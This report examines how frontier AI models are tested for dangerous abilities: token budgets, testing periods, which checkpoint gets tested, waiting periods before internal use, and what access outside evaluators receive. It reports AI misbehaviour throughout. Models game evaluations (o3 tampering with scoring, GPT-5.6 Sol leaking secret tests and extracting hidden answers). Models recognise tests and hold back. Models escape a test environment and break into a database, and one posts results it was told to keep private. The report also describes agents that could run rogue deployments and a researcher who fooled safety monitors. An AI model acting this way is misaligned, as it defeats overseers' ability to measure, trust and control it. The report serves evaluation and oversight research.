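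*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, June 2026) extended the question to other subjects. The researchers, most of them at UK AISI, ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five public benchmarks, with budgets well above the usual ones. They made ten runs at each task, five with feedback on whether each submitted answer was right and five without. The table gives the average gain across the models, in percentage points, when the budget rose from the top of the usual range to the researchers' limit.

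| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical advice | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

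The gains on mathematics and expert knowledge varied widely between models, and the mathematics result comes from only 12 problems. The gains on the two programming benchmarks were small partly because the usual token budgets are already large. When UK AISI instead measured from 1 million to 10 million tokens, performance on these benchmarks rose by about 25%. But unlike the hacking results, the near-zero gain on SWE-Bench Pro between 16 million and 30 million tokens shows that a developer can sometimes reach the point where more tokens add almost nothing.

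McFadyen and colleagues also reanalysed the institute's hacking data. They counted a model as still improving if its score was rising by at least one percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens. By this measure, all ten models were still improving at the 50-million-token limit on the capture-the-flag suite, and three of five were still improving at 100 million tokens on The Last Ones. The threshold is low, so the results show that these models' scores had not levelled off completely, but not that every model had large gains left.

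A larger budget helps more when models get feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, it raised scores by 15.5 points when models were told whether each answer was right and by 8.3 points when they were not. UK AISI concludes that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an attack, and little where feedback is weak or absent. Because feedback from laboratory work is slow, the hacking results are a poor guide to how much a larger budget would help in biology. None of the study's benchmarks tests weapons-related biology.

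### Fixed limits and newer models

A limit that was adequate for last year's models may be too low for this year's. In the mathematics tests, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving early, while later models generally kept improving at larger budgets. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models did better mostly because they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably. Reductions in token use were a less consistent source of improvement.

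UK AISI has measured how the token limit affects time horizons, defined as the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For one recent model, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimate from about 40 minutes to about four hours. For the strongest models, the estimate rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is less certain because the longest task in the institute's suite two months earlier was 12 hours, so the estimate probably extends past anything the models attempted. The higher limit also made the institute's estimate of the trend over the past year about 60% steeper.

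The institute nevertheless keeps a limit of 2.5 million tokens for its main trend line. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) explains that the limit and a simple scaffold make results comparable over time and keep success rates low enough to measure, but acknowledges that this approach understates what the models can do. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt with the limit in place, and solved the sixth on every attempt once the institute removed it.

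A low token limit is sensible for comparing models over time, but not for ruling out a dangerous ability. The Last Ones would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A developer that tested with 10 million would have recorded no completions, even for models that finished the attack with more.

### What an attacker could spend

Measuring how scores rise with the token budget is one of the few ways testers can quantify part of g. Suppose a model scores 35 at 50 million tokens against a threshold of 50, and each doubling of the budget has added 4 points. An attacker who uses 16 times as many tokens doubles the budget four more times. If the pattern holds, this adds 16 points and the model reaches 51. At the institute's highest price, such an attempt would cost less than $1,000, so many attackers could afford it. The developer would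 have to include those 16 points in g, or show that each doubling had begun to add fewer points.

The same pattern makes 50 harder to reach for models that score further below it. If this model had scored 10, it would need ten more doublings to reach 50, or 1,024 times as many tokens. At the same price, each attempt would cost about $61,000. Some criminal groups could pay that once, but fewer could pay for repeated failures. The calculation also assumes that scores keep rising in the same way far beyond the token counts anyone has tested, and UK AISI cautions that its curves could change shape with larger samples.

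Irregular also proposes measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If one run in five succeeds and each costs $10, a success costs $50. The cost per success is high at small token budgets because few runs succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that were already failing. UK AISI suggests using the lowest point to choose a budget without overspending. That suits a tester with limited money, but a state or a determined criminal may be willing to pay much more for one success. A test meant to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability should therefore use a larger budget.

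UK AISI says it now tests the strongest models at several budgets, including very large ones for the hardest tasks. It is also trying to define a minimum informative budget by checking whether a model has stopped solving new tasks as the budget grows, and to forecast results at large budgets from runs with smaller ones. These forecasts would be particularly useful to developers, because long runs also take up days before a release.

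Running more computers in parallel does not always shorten testing. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with several shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens. Splitting the tokens worked best on questions that a model answers without using a computer, and worst on tasks such as programming, where each step depends on the last. Measuring what a model can do in a 29-hour attack requires letting it run for 29 hours.

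### OpenAI's shorter testing periods in 2025

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Its sources were eight people who either worked at OpenAI or tested its models from outside, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025). The Decoder noted that testers had days to evaluate o3, compared with six months for GPT-4. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reported that some evaluators got less than a week, and quoted a current tester who called the change reckless and said the company should be growing more cautious.

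The testers' most specific evidence was about GPT-4. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* reports a source's claim that testers found dangerous abilities only two months into the tests. If that is right, a week of the same testing would have missed them.

The six months included repairs as well as tests. The Financial Times (2023) described a "red team" that probed GPT-4 by hand for six months. One member, Andrew White, asked it to suggest a compound that could act as a chemical weapon. He connected the model to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers, and it found a place to make the compound. OpenAI used such findings to block similar answers before the wider release, so comparing the six months with a few days in 2025 probably exaggerates how much OpenAI had cut the testing itself. White's result also depended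 on a good idea about which tools to supply, and such ideas are easy to lose when the schedule is short.

OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Within days, METR publicly made a complaint similar to that of the newspaper's unnamed sources.

### METR's tests of o3 and o4-mini

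METR tested two OpenAI models before their release on April 16, 2025. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* the company's newest models quotes METR as saying that it did the testing "in a relatively short time" and used only simple agent scaffolds. METR expected that more elicitation effort could produce higher scores. It also said that testing a model's abilities before release was not enough by itself to manage the risks.

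OpenAI's system card (2025) states that METR's work "spanned 15 days" and was done on earlier checkpoints of the models. The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI model to date* puts it at three weeks. Both may be right, because 15 working days make three weeks. OpenAI also gave METR some of its internal test results and helped it interpret them.

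METR estimated that o3 and o4-mini had a 50% chance of completing tasks of about an hour and a half and an hour and a quarter, respectively. These results exceeded METR's projections from earlier models. METR judged that they did not suggest o3 posed significant catastrophic risks, but it considered its testing effort limited and did not estimate how much more capability further effort might have revealed. In its system card summary, OpenAI mentions that accounting for known elicitation gaps may be important, but it leaves out METR's statement that it expected higher scores with more effort. That statement was the most relevant one for readers deciding how much weight to give the results.

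OpenAI placed both models below its High threshold in all three areas it tracked, including AI self-improvement. It also ran its own tests, so METR's short evaluation was not the only evidence for that decision. But the outside check was weaker than a reader could have known from the card alone.

METR had also faced tight limits when testing other OpenAI models. It received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before the model's release in February 2025. In METR's preliminary tests, o1-preview and o1-mini did not outperform the best public model it had evaluated, but METR could not confidently put an upper bound on their abilities.

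### Stated testing periods

The table lists the testing periods that developers, evaluators or the press have reported. It also includes one 2026 evaluation with published budgets but no stated testing period.

| Model and release date | Who tested | Stated period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Outside red team | Six months | Financial Times |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | Access one week before release | METR |
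| o3, April 2025 | OpenAI staff and outside testers | Days | The Decoder |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or three weeks | OpenAI; The Decoder |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | UK AISI | Not stated; ten runs of up to 100 million tokens on The Last Ones | AISI |

These rows show a sharp difference between 2023 and early 2025, though the kinds of testing also differed. They do not show whether testing periods have lengthened since mid-2025. UK AISI's account of Mythos Preview gives details of tokens and runs but not the number of days, so it cannot be compared with METR's 15 days. The EU's Code of Practice now suggests a minimum testing time, but compliance is hard to judge if neither the developer nor its evaluators publish the dates.

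### What automation speeds up

OpenAI's argument is strongest for tests that already exist. Once a team has written a set of hacking exercises and a program to grade them, it can run thousands of attempts on a new model at the same time. Automation can also save compute. UK AISI has released a tool called optstop that ends a test once the estimate is precise or stable enough. Rerunning old tests this way may take a day instead of the weeks it once took.

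To find out why a new model fails, someone has to read the failed runs, guess at a cause, change the prompt or scaffold, and run the test again. Suppose each round takes one day of running tests and one day of reading and repair. Fifteen days then allow seven rounds, and six months allow about 90. If automation made the tests instantaneous, 15 days would allow 15 rounds, about twice as many but still only a sixth of the number that fit into six months without automation. The real difference is probably smaller, because a larger team can follow several leads at once and scaffolds built for earlier models save time if they suit the new one.

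METR's experience with o3 shows why reading through test runs takes time. By OpenAI's account, the model cheated in about 1% of all attempts. In one task that asked it to make a program run faster, it successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) explains that METR looked for unusually high scores on some tasks, and on others had another model read the outputs and report suspicious ones. Both methods flagged many honest runs, and for three groups of tasks METR's staff examined every run by hand. They found far more attempts at cheating than the high scores alone had revealed, because many of the attempts had failed. Successful cheating inflates a score, so a tester who misses it will overestimate the model's abilities.

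Some of the reading has since become easier to automate. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that an AI review of the reasoning of GPT-5, released in August 2025, helped establish that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and detected many cases of cheating. METR added that the approach would need considerable work as models became more capable. The review also depended on access to the model's reasoning, which shows more than its answers alone.

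Automation saves little time when the tests still have to be written. UK AISI reported in May 2026 that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview had almost reached the top of its suite of hacking exercises, and that only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Human experts have to design new tasks of that length and, ideally, attempt them to establish how long they take. Developers can do much of this before a model is ready, but if they wait until they see from its scores that the old tests are too easy, they have to do it in the few days before release.

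A developer that believes a short testing period was enough could support this by publishing its daily scores as testers fixed problems. A score that stopped rising well before the end would be evidence that more time would have added little. If the score was still rising on the last day, the developer stopped too early, just as a test stops too early when the model is still solving new tasks at the token limit.

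## Which version of the model gets tested, and when

Developers also choose which version of a model to test. During training, which takes weeks or months, the developer saves copies of the model called checkpoints. Testers can start early on a checkpoint while the model is still changing, or wait for the finished model and test it under a release deadline.

### Early checkpoints and final ones

Testing an early checkpoint gives testers time to read failed runs, repair the scaffold and fine-tune the model on the tasks. But their results are for a version that won't be released. The developer may go on to train the model for longer, improve its use of tools or make it refuse more often. Testing the final model avoids this problem, but testers can't begin until the developer stops making changes, often shortly before the planned release.

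Developers also change models in response to tests. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes a cycle of tests, fixes and more tests before a developer decides whether to release a model. Anthropic has proposed a similar cycle for misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. If tests show signs of misalignment, the developer rewinds the fine-tuning as far as necessary, retrains the model and repeats the process. Each fix creates a new version, so unless testers rerun everything at the end, some results will be for versions the developer has replaced.

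When the score M comes from a checkpoint, the condition for ruling a model out needs another term. Let d be the largest plausible gain from the training still to come. The condition is then

M + g + d < T

If a checkpoint scores 35, the allowance for further elicitation is 10 and the threshold is 50, the final model will stay below the threshold only if the remaining training adds less than 5 points. This gain, d, depends on the ability being tested. Models learn most of their factual knowledge in pretraining, so a late checkpoint is probably a good guide to what the final model will know about viruses. But they learn much of their skill with tools and long tasks afterwards, so the same checkpoint may be a poor guide to how well the final model can hack.

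Later training can also make a model harder to test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) puts awareness of being tested at 1–2% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.6% in experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Because these are different models, the figures do not measure how much a single model changed. A model that recognises a test can hold back, which is a reason to keep the results from earlier checkpoints even after testing the final one.

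### Testing at intervals during training

A developer can also test repeatedly during training and stop before the model becomes dangerous. Anthropic's 2023 policy required a test at every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. It also set a 6x safety buffer, so a test would give a warning at one sixth of the effective compute at which the model would become dangerous.

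Suppose a model would become dangerous at 6 units of effective compute, so the test gives a warning at 1. In the worst case, testers examine the model just below 1 unit and it passes. The next test is due at just under 4 units, and effective compute can then grow by a factor of 6/4, or 1.5, before the model becomes dangerous. Training can continue within that margin while testers work.

The slack shrinks if the next test comes late or if elicitation was weak. Let I be the actual growth in effective compute between tests. Let k be the factor by which weak elicitation made the model look smaller than it was, so that k is 2 if a model with 2 units scored like one with 1. Then

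slack = 6 / (I × k)

A result of 1 means the model is at the dangerous level when the next test begins, and a result below 1 means it has already passed that level.

| Growth before the next test | Elicitation as planned (k = 1) | Weak elicitation (k = 1.5) | Weaker elicitation (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x, on time | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| 5x | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 6x | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| 8x | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.38 |

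With k at 2, the model passes the first test at almost 2 units instead of 1. It becomes dangerous after growing threefold, but the next test is not due until it has grown fourfold. That test would probably give a warning even with the same poor methods, because the model would appear to have 4 units, but the warning would come too late. UK AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would. If testers missed all of that gain, k would be much larger. At k = 20, a model that narrowly passed would already have more than three times the effective compute at which it became dangerous.

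Weak elicitation is a particular problem for models still in training, because they have not been through every stage of it. If the fine-tuning Anthropic promised before each test falls short of what the finished model will receive, k is above 1 even when testers do everything the policy requires.

The slack can also be short in calendar time. Suppose a training run uses the same computing power every day, its algorithms do not change, and a model narrowly passes a test on day 10. If the next test is due on day 40 and the model could become dangerous on day 60, there are 20 days to finish the test and act on the result. Under the EU's Code of Practice, quoted in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk. That is 28 calendar days, so testing would end on day 68, and the model could become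 dangerous before then unless the developer paused training.

According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), OpenAI found that Astra was extremely good at hacking and paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more safety tests. A pause that long would cover the eight missing days in the example, but the developer has to notice that it needs one.

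AISI suggests triggers for testing that do not depend on measuring effective compute. One is a model beating the previous best scores on general capability benchmarks, during training or after release. Others are significant changes to the system, such as new tools or a longer context window, and advances elsewhere that help users get more out of the model. Benchmarks are cheap enough to run often, and they measure ability more directly than compute does. But a poor set-up can also lower benchmark scores, so the problem of k remains.

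### Evidence that developers test during training

Anthropic and OpenAI have both reported testing partly trained models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic's check for models holding back, published with Claude Opus 4.6, included two partly trained checkpoints. OpenAI disclosed that interim versions of a model had found the clue in its protein-binding test, so it must have run the test on them.

These reports do not show whether either company tested at the intervals it once promised. To check, an outsider would need the effective compute and score at each test. A list of checkpoints with their dates, training compute and scores would also let readers estimate d from the trend. The companies no longer promise a figure for the interval, so they have less reason to publish one.

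Outside assessors may provide more evidence. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four of them, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the company as offering them checkpoints, training data and other internal resources. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one of these projects, in which six evaluators will spend four months studying models throughout training, testing and internal use. The project concerns whether models try to undermine their developer's controls, so it will not necessarily show how well OpenAI elicits dangerous abilities. It follows joint work in which models increasingly favoured what a grader wanted over their instructions as reinforcement learning progressed, which shows that checkpoints from one run can behave differently.

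### OpenAI's near-final versions

Testing an unfinished version of a model can complicate the results, as it did with OpenAI's o1. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the American and British government institutes, tested a version from before the December 2024 release that had problems calling tools and formatting its output. The institutes tried their tests on a set of practice tasks, adjusted the prompts and software based on the results, and ran the full set. Some faults remained, so they did more work on the practice tasks and ran everything again.

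The early o1 solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges within ten attempts, against 35% for the best comparison model. But on the UK institute's easier challenges it solved 79%, against 90% for the best comparison model, and on a harder group it tied with that model at 46%. It may have been weaker on those tasks, or the remaining faults may have held it back. The institutes wrote that a version better optimised for using tools might do better on many tests, and they made no claims about other versions of o1. Repeating the tests on the released model would have shown how much the faults mattered.

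OpenAI also gave METR earlier checkpoints of o3 and o4-mini in 2025. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reported that a former technical employee called testing such checkpoints bad practice. OpenAI maintained that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

This is a reasonable defence if the remaining changes are small and unrelated to the dangerous ability, such as adjustments to a model's tone. Repeating months of expert work after every minor change would also be wasteful. But a threshold decision depends on the score, and "nearly identical" versions may score differently. The early o1 had much in common with the released model, yet the institutes thought that better tool use could change many of their results. The defence also does not cover faults that OpenAI fixes after the tests, since a fix can raise a score as well as make a model safer.

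The best support for this defence would be scores for both versions on the same tests. Developers can rerun automated tests overnight, so they could run these on both versions and run the expensive studies with human participants only on the earlier checkpoint. It is unclear whether OpenAI has published such scores for o1 or o3.

Small differences between versions would still be hard to detect. On OpenAI's 156-question test of laboratory troubleshooting, two equally able versions scoring near 50% could differ by as much as 11 points by chance, at the usual 95% level. Asking both versions the same questions, several times each, would narrow that margin.

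METR had access to GPT-5 from July 10, 2025, four weeks before its release on August 7, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. It worked on the evaluation for three weeks and shared preliminary results on August 1, leaving OpenAI six days to act on them without delaying the release. Any substantial fix in those days would have produced a version METR had not tested.

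SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra are the clearest case in which the version changed a published result. One variant rarely refused, and its replacement always did. Both used the same checkpoint, so a system card that names only the checkpoint does not fully specify what testers examined. It would also have to give the version of the safeguards and the date of each test.

### Anthropic's snapshots and Google's previews

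Anthropic's check on Opus 4.6 covered four versions of the model, including a helpful-only one. Testing several versions makes it less likely that testers miss an ability because one version refuses, holds back or lacks some training. The cautious way to rule out a threshold is to use the highest score from any version as M. If a snapshot scores 38 and the final model 34, using 38 guards against the possibility that later training hid the ability rather than removed it.

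The method works only if readers can see each version's score. An average over the four would hide the difference between 38 and 34, and a single unlabelled score could come from any of them. If the highest score came from the final model, scores might still have been rising when training ended. If it came from an early snapshot, testers would need to find out why the later ones did worse.

Google DeepMind gave outside testers black-box access to a February 2024 checkpoint of Gemini 1.5 Pro, so they could send requests but not examine the model's internals. They had access for "a number of weeks", according to the company's technical report, quoted in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. The date at least identifies the version tested, but the results are weak evidence about later updates, which would need to be tested again.

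Previews make the timing harder to judge. If a company opens a preview to the public but tests only the version it later releases in full, people could already have misused the preview. Google DeepMind promises regular testing in its framework but does not specify which version testers should use. Google's cloud service let customers fine-tune Gemini 1.5. Under AISI's criteria, offering fine-tuning is a reason to test again, because it gives users a new way to bring out a model's abilities.

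### Internal use before release

Even a thorough test of the final checkpoint comes after the developer's staff have started using the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) gives three reasons why such tests are insufficient. First, some of the most severe risks of losing control of a model may arise inside the company, often long before release. A misaligned model might set up unauthorised copies of itself or tamper with the training of its successor. Second, many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where staff use the model. Third, models may recognise that they are being tested.

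Apollo Research has an interest in the conclusion, since it was seeking the kind of access it argues for, but incidents in July 2026 support the first reason. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that two OpenAI models without guardrails, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In another incident, an unreleased model ignored instructions to keep its benchmark results private, got onto the internet and posted them publicly. Testing just before release would have been too late to prevent either incident.

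METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) called for earlier tests and for better forecasts of a model's abilities before training begins. It pointed out that even storing a powerful model's weights is risky, because someone may steal them. On that view, the relevant date for a test is when dangerous weights first exist, which may be partway through training.

Internal use matters most for the thresholds on automated AI research, because a company's own staff would use that ability. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of its internal code. If a company tests for research ability only before public release, the model may already have been speeding up its research for weeks. Delaying only the release can leave this problem in place. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against such a delay unless the company also delays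 development and internal use. Otherwise, the company can spend the delay using its best model to build the next one.

### A waiting period before internal use

A waiting period would give testers time with a model before the company's staff put it to work. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), posted on the online forum LessWrong on November 11, proposes a legal minimum for this period. A developer would file a checkpoint's hash, a short fingerprint of its exact weights, with an auditor, and could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems, such as those involving long tasks or many agents working together, take longer to find.

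The rule would apply to a family of models once any of its checkpoints was above a minimum level of ability and substantially more capable than the last model to complete a wait. A developer that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early, for example if a harmful model was already causing damage and the developer had a patched model that could counter it.

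The hash would settle the argument over near-final versions, at least for internal use. Any further training changes the weights, so the new version needs its own hash and wait. annawang also considers starting the wait with a checkpoint sufficiently similar to the one the company will use, which would save time but bring back the question of what counts as similar.

Suppose the wait is 10 days and a developer files a new checkpoint every five days. After the first wait, its staff always use a version that is 10 to 15 days old. If testers find a fault on day 8 and the developer files a repaired version on day 10, nobody can use that version until day 20. The delay caused by a late discovery gives the developer a reason to test early, but also a reason to leave minor faults alone.

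The proposal would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because it exempts safety testing and the models attacked during a test of their hacking ability. A fixed number of days also does not guarantee good elicitation, since a company could let the time pass with little testing. Ending the wait only when the developer meets a condition would address that, but an auditor can count days much more easily than judge the quality of a test.

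The developer could keep training during the wait. annawang decided against blocking the next checkpoint's training because that would give developers a reason to submit fewer checkpoints. Blocking it might also create an overhang, in which better algorithms accumulate during the delay and cause a jump in ability afterwards. But if training continues, the model can become dangerous while testers are still examining an earlier version, which is the same problem the 1.5x slack was meant to solve.

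Later that month, Anthropic adopted a waiting period of its own. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for legislated speed limits to prevent AI systems from improving themselves without restraint. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on future models. The Straits Times' article of the same title (2026) adds that the delay could grow.

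This commitment is narrower than annawang's proposal. It restricts one kind of internal use, so staff could presumably still use the model for other work. The 14-day period starts after training, so the commitment does not clearly cover a checkpoint that researchers use while training continues. Reuters describes a limit on use but no required test or filing with an auditor. Fourteen calendar days include 10 business days, half the time the EU's code considers appropriate, though testers could start earlier on a checkpoint.

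Waiting may slow progress only modestly. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) added a wait to an AI Futures Project model that forecasts the arrival of artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI far more capable than people. In that model, a 14-day wait delayed ASI by 37 days and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126. Amodei proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days for the industry. The delays are short because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly behind.

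Gould and Bostock meant this as a criticism, because Amodei had hoped to gain a year or two. But the same result supports waiting for tests, since a developer could give testers 60 days with each model without slowing its research much. The figures depend on the forecasting model's assumptions about how quickly AI will speed up research, which nobody can check yet. They also leave out the commercial cost of waiting when a rival does not, and Anthropic's commitment binds only Anthropic.

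## What outside evaluators are given

Outside evaluators can check how well a developer uses its testing time, but only with what the developer gives them. An evaluator with an ordinary account gets the same access as a customer, to the released model with its safeguards in place. The developer's own staff can do much more with the same model, and so could someone who stole the weights. A low score from an ordinary account therefore needs a large allowance for further elicitation, g.

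### Kinds of access

Six things beyond an ordinary account make a difference:

- Helpful-only version: evaluators can measure abilities that refusals would hide, without spending their time on jailbreaks.
- Raw chain of thought, the full reasoning that a model writes before it answers: evaluators can look for signs that a model misread a tool's output, ran out of room or chose to fail. Customers often see only a summary.
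- Fine-tuning: evaluators can train the model on the kind of task under test, as a thief could. The developer can run the training on its own computers, so the weights need not leave the company.
- The developer's scaffold, or a guide to it: evaluators can start from a set-up that already suits the model instead of building one during a short test.
- Internal test results: evaluators can concentrate on areas where the model came close to a threshold. They can also compare scores, since a result far below the developer's suggests a fault in their own set-up.
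- Freedom to publish: evaluators can tell readers that a score was low because the test was weak.

In 2025, for example, readers could learn of METR's doubts about its o3 test because METR published its own account.

Evaluators with black-box access can only send a model questions and read its answers. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue that evaluations should go deeper, because examining a model's internals can uncover latent risks. Apollo Research (2026) argues that a model that can deceive and recognise tests could behave well during a test and differently in use. Apollo therefore wants white-box access, which lets evaluators examine the computations inside a model. The same argument applies to dangerous abilities, since wrong answers look alike whether a model cannot do a task or is holding back.

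### Outside tests in 2024 and 2025

The American and British institutes tested o1 during what they called a limited period of access before its release in December 2024. The version they received lacked some of the safety measures that OpenAI planned for the public model. This may have made refusals less of a problem, but it also had tool-use faults that took up part of their time.

US AISI and UK AISI set tight limits on each run in the American hacking tests. They stopped an attempt after 100 messages, each with one tool call, and cut off any command after 180 seconds. They also spent much less per task than hiring a person would have cost, and warned that this could understate the model's ability relative to people. They expected users to discover better techniques after the release, and wrote that clearer conclusions would require more time, more resources, more agent designs and monitoring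 of the model in use.

The institutes did have expertise that most private evaluators lack. Specialists from the US National Security Agency and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read transcripts of the hacking tests and commented on how realistic the tasks were. The Frontier Model Forum considers outside assessment particularly helpful in specialised or classified areas, where a developer may lack the data or expertise to test its own model.

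When METR tested GPT-4.5 in February 2025, it had one week with an earlier checkpoint. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* cautions that the model in use may perform slightly differently from the one OpenAI tested, depending on final parameters, system updates and other factors. METR's result therefore needed an allowance for later changes to the model as well as for the short test. METR also did most of its reported work on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a single week, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*.

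For GPT-5 in August 2025, METR had four weeks, access to the model's reasoning, and a new kind of information, OpenAI's answers to what METR called an assurance checklist. METR reported that the answers increased its confidence that its capability and monitoring results were not misleading. Such answers can matter as much as further tests. For example, if a developer had trained a model to make its reasoning look harmless, reading that reasoning would reveal little, and an outsider would have no easy way to discover the training. But METR had to rely on OpenAI to answer accurately.

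Sato, a METR employee, wrote on the forum LessWrong that METR had redacted details of the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report to OpenAI, and that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions. That is reassuring about METR's honesty, but without those details outsiders cannot judge whether the checklist included the right questions.

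Later tests were shorter again. METR had two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and SecureBio tested two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 over eight days in April 2026. Developers were sharing more information with some evaluators but did not consistently give them more time.

### The Frontier Risk Report

METR got broader access in early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it study their most capable internal models and gave it non-public information, such as how their own staff used the models. METR used six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges that ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight. It published the results in May as its first Frontier Risk Report.

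METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also found that the agents could not hide a large one from an active investigation, or keep it running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR said its access let it state these limits without the caveats its earlier projects had needed.

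This limit differs from the one a threshold test needs, because METR did not establish the most that any model could do. It studied the companies' defences as well, and judged that the agents could not get past a serious response. An evaluator can sometimes make such a judgement even when g is uncertain, because a model needs more than ability to succeed. But the judgement holds only for a short time. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, and it began a second assessment in August.

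A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the role of a misbehaving model to test the software that monitors the company's agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but they would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR inferred that it would be very hard for current models to do the same, because it knew from information about their architecture that they could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. An outsider with an ordinary account could not have made this argument.

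That spring, METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's reasoning in one section of its February 2026 Risk Report. METR judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research and development. Anthropic had supplied a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR marked where non-public evidence had informed its view, and revised its review in anticipation of changes to Anthropic's report.

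This is good evidence that a developer's co-operation doesn't guarantee a favourable verdict. METR could identify a weak argument by reviewing documents, without running new tests. But a reviewer who finds the evidence insufficient still can't say what better elicitation would have found.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR published a test of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had given METR most of the kinds of access that evaluators ask for, including the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version without the usual guardrails, and the raw chain of thought. OpenAI also supplied some of its own benchmark scores, a guide for setting up its Codex scaffold, and updated answers to questions from the Frontier Risk Report. METR does not list fine-tuning among the access it received.

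METR set out to measure Sol's time horizon at a 50% success rate. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the tasks would take a person between a few minutes and a day. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its ReAct scaffold. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited a fault in the test environment or used a strategy the task ruled out. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

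METR's estimate depended almost entirely on what it did with these runs.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

Suppose, for example, that a model makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks, with four honest successes, three honest failures and three cheats. If testers count the cheats as failures, the success rate is 40% and the time horizon is below 16 hours. If they count them as successes, the rate is 70% and the horizon is longer. If they leave them out, the rate is 57%, which is also above half but is based on only seven attempts. Near the top of the suite, the result can then depend on longer tasks that METR doesn't have. When METR left out Sol's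 cheating, it had no data for several of its most informative long tasks, and the upper end of the interval was more than five years of full-time work.

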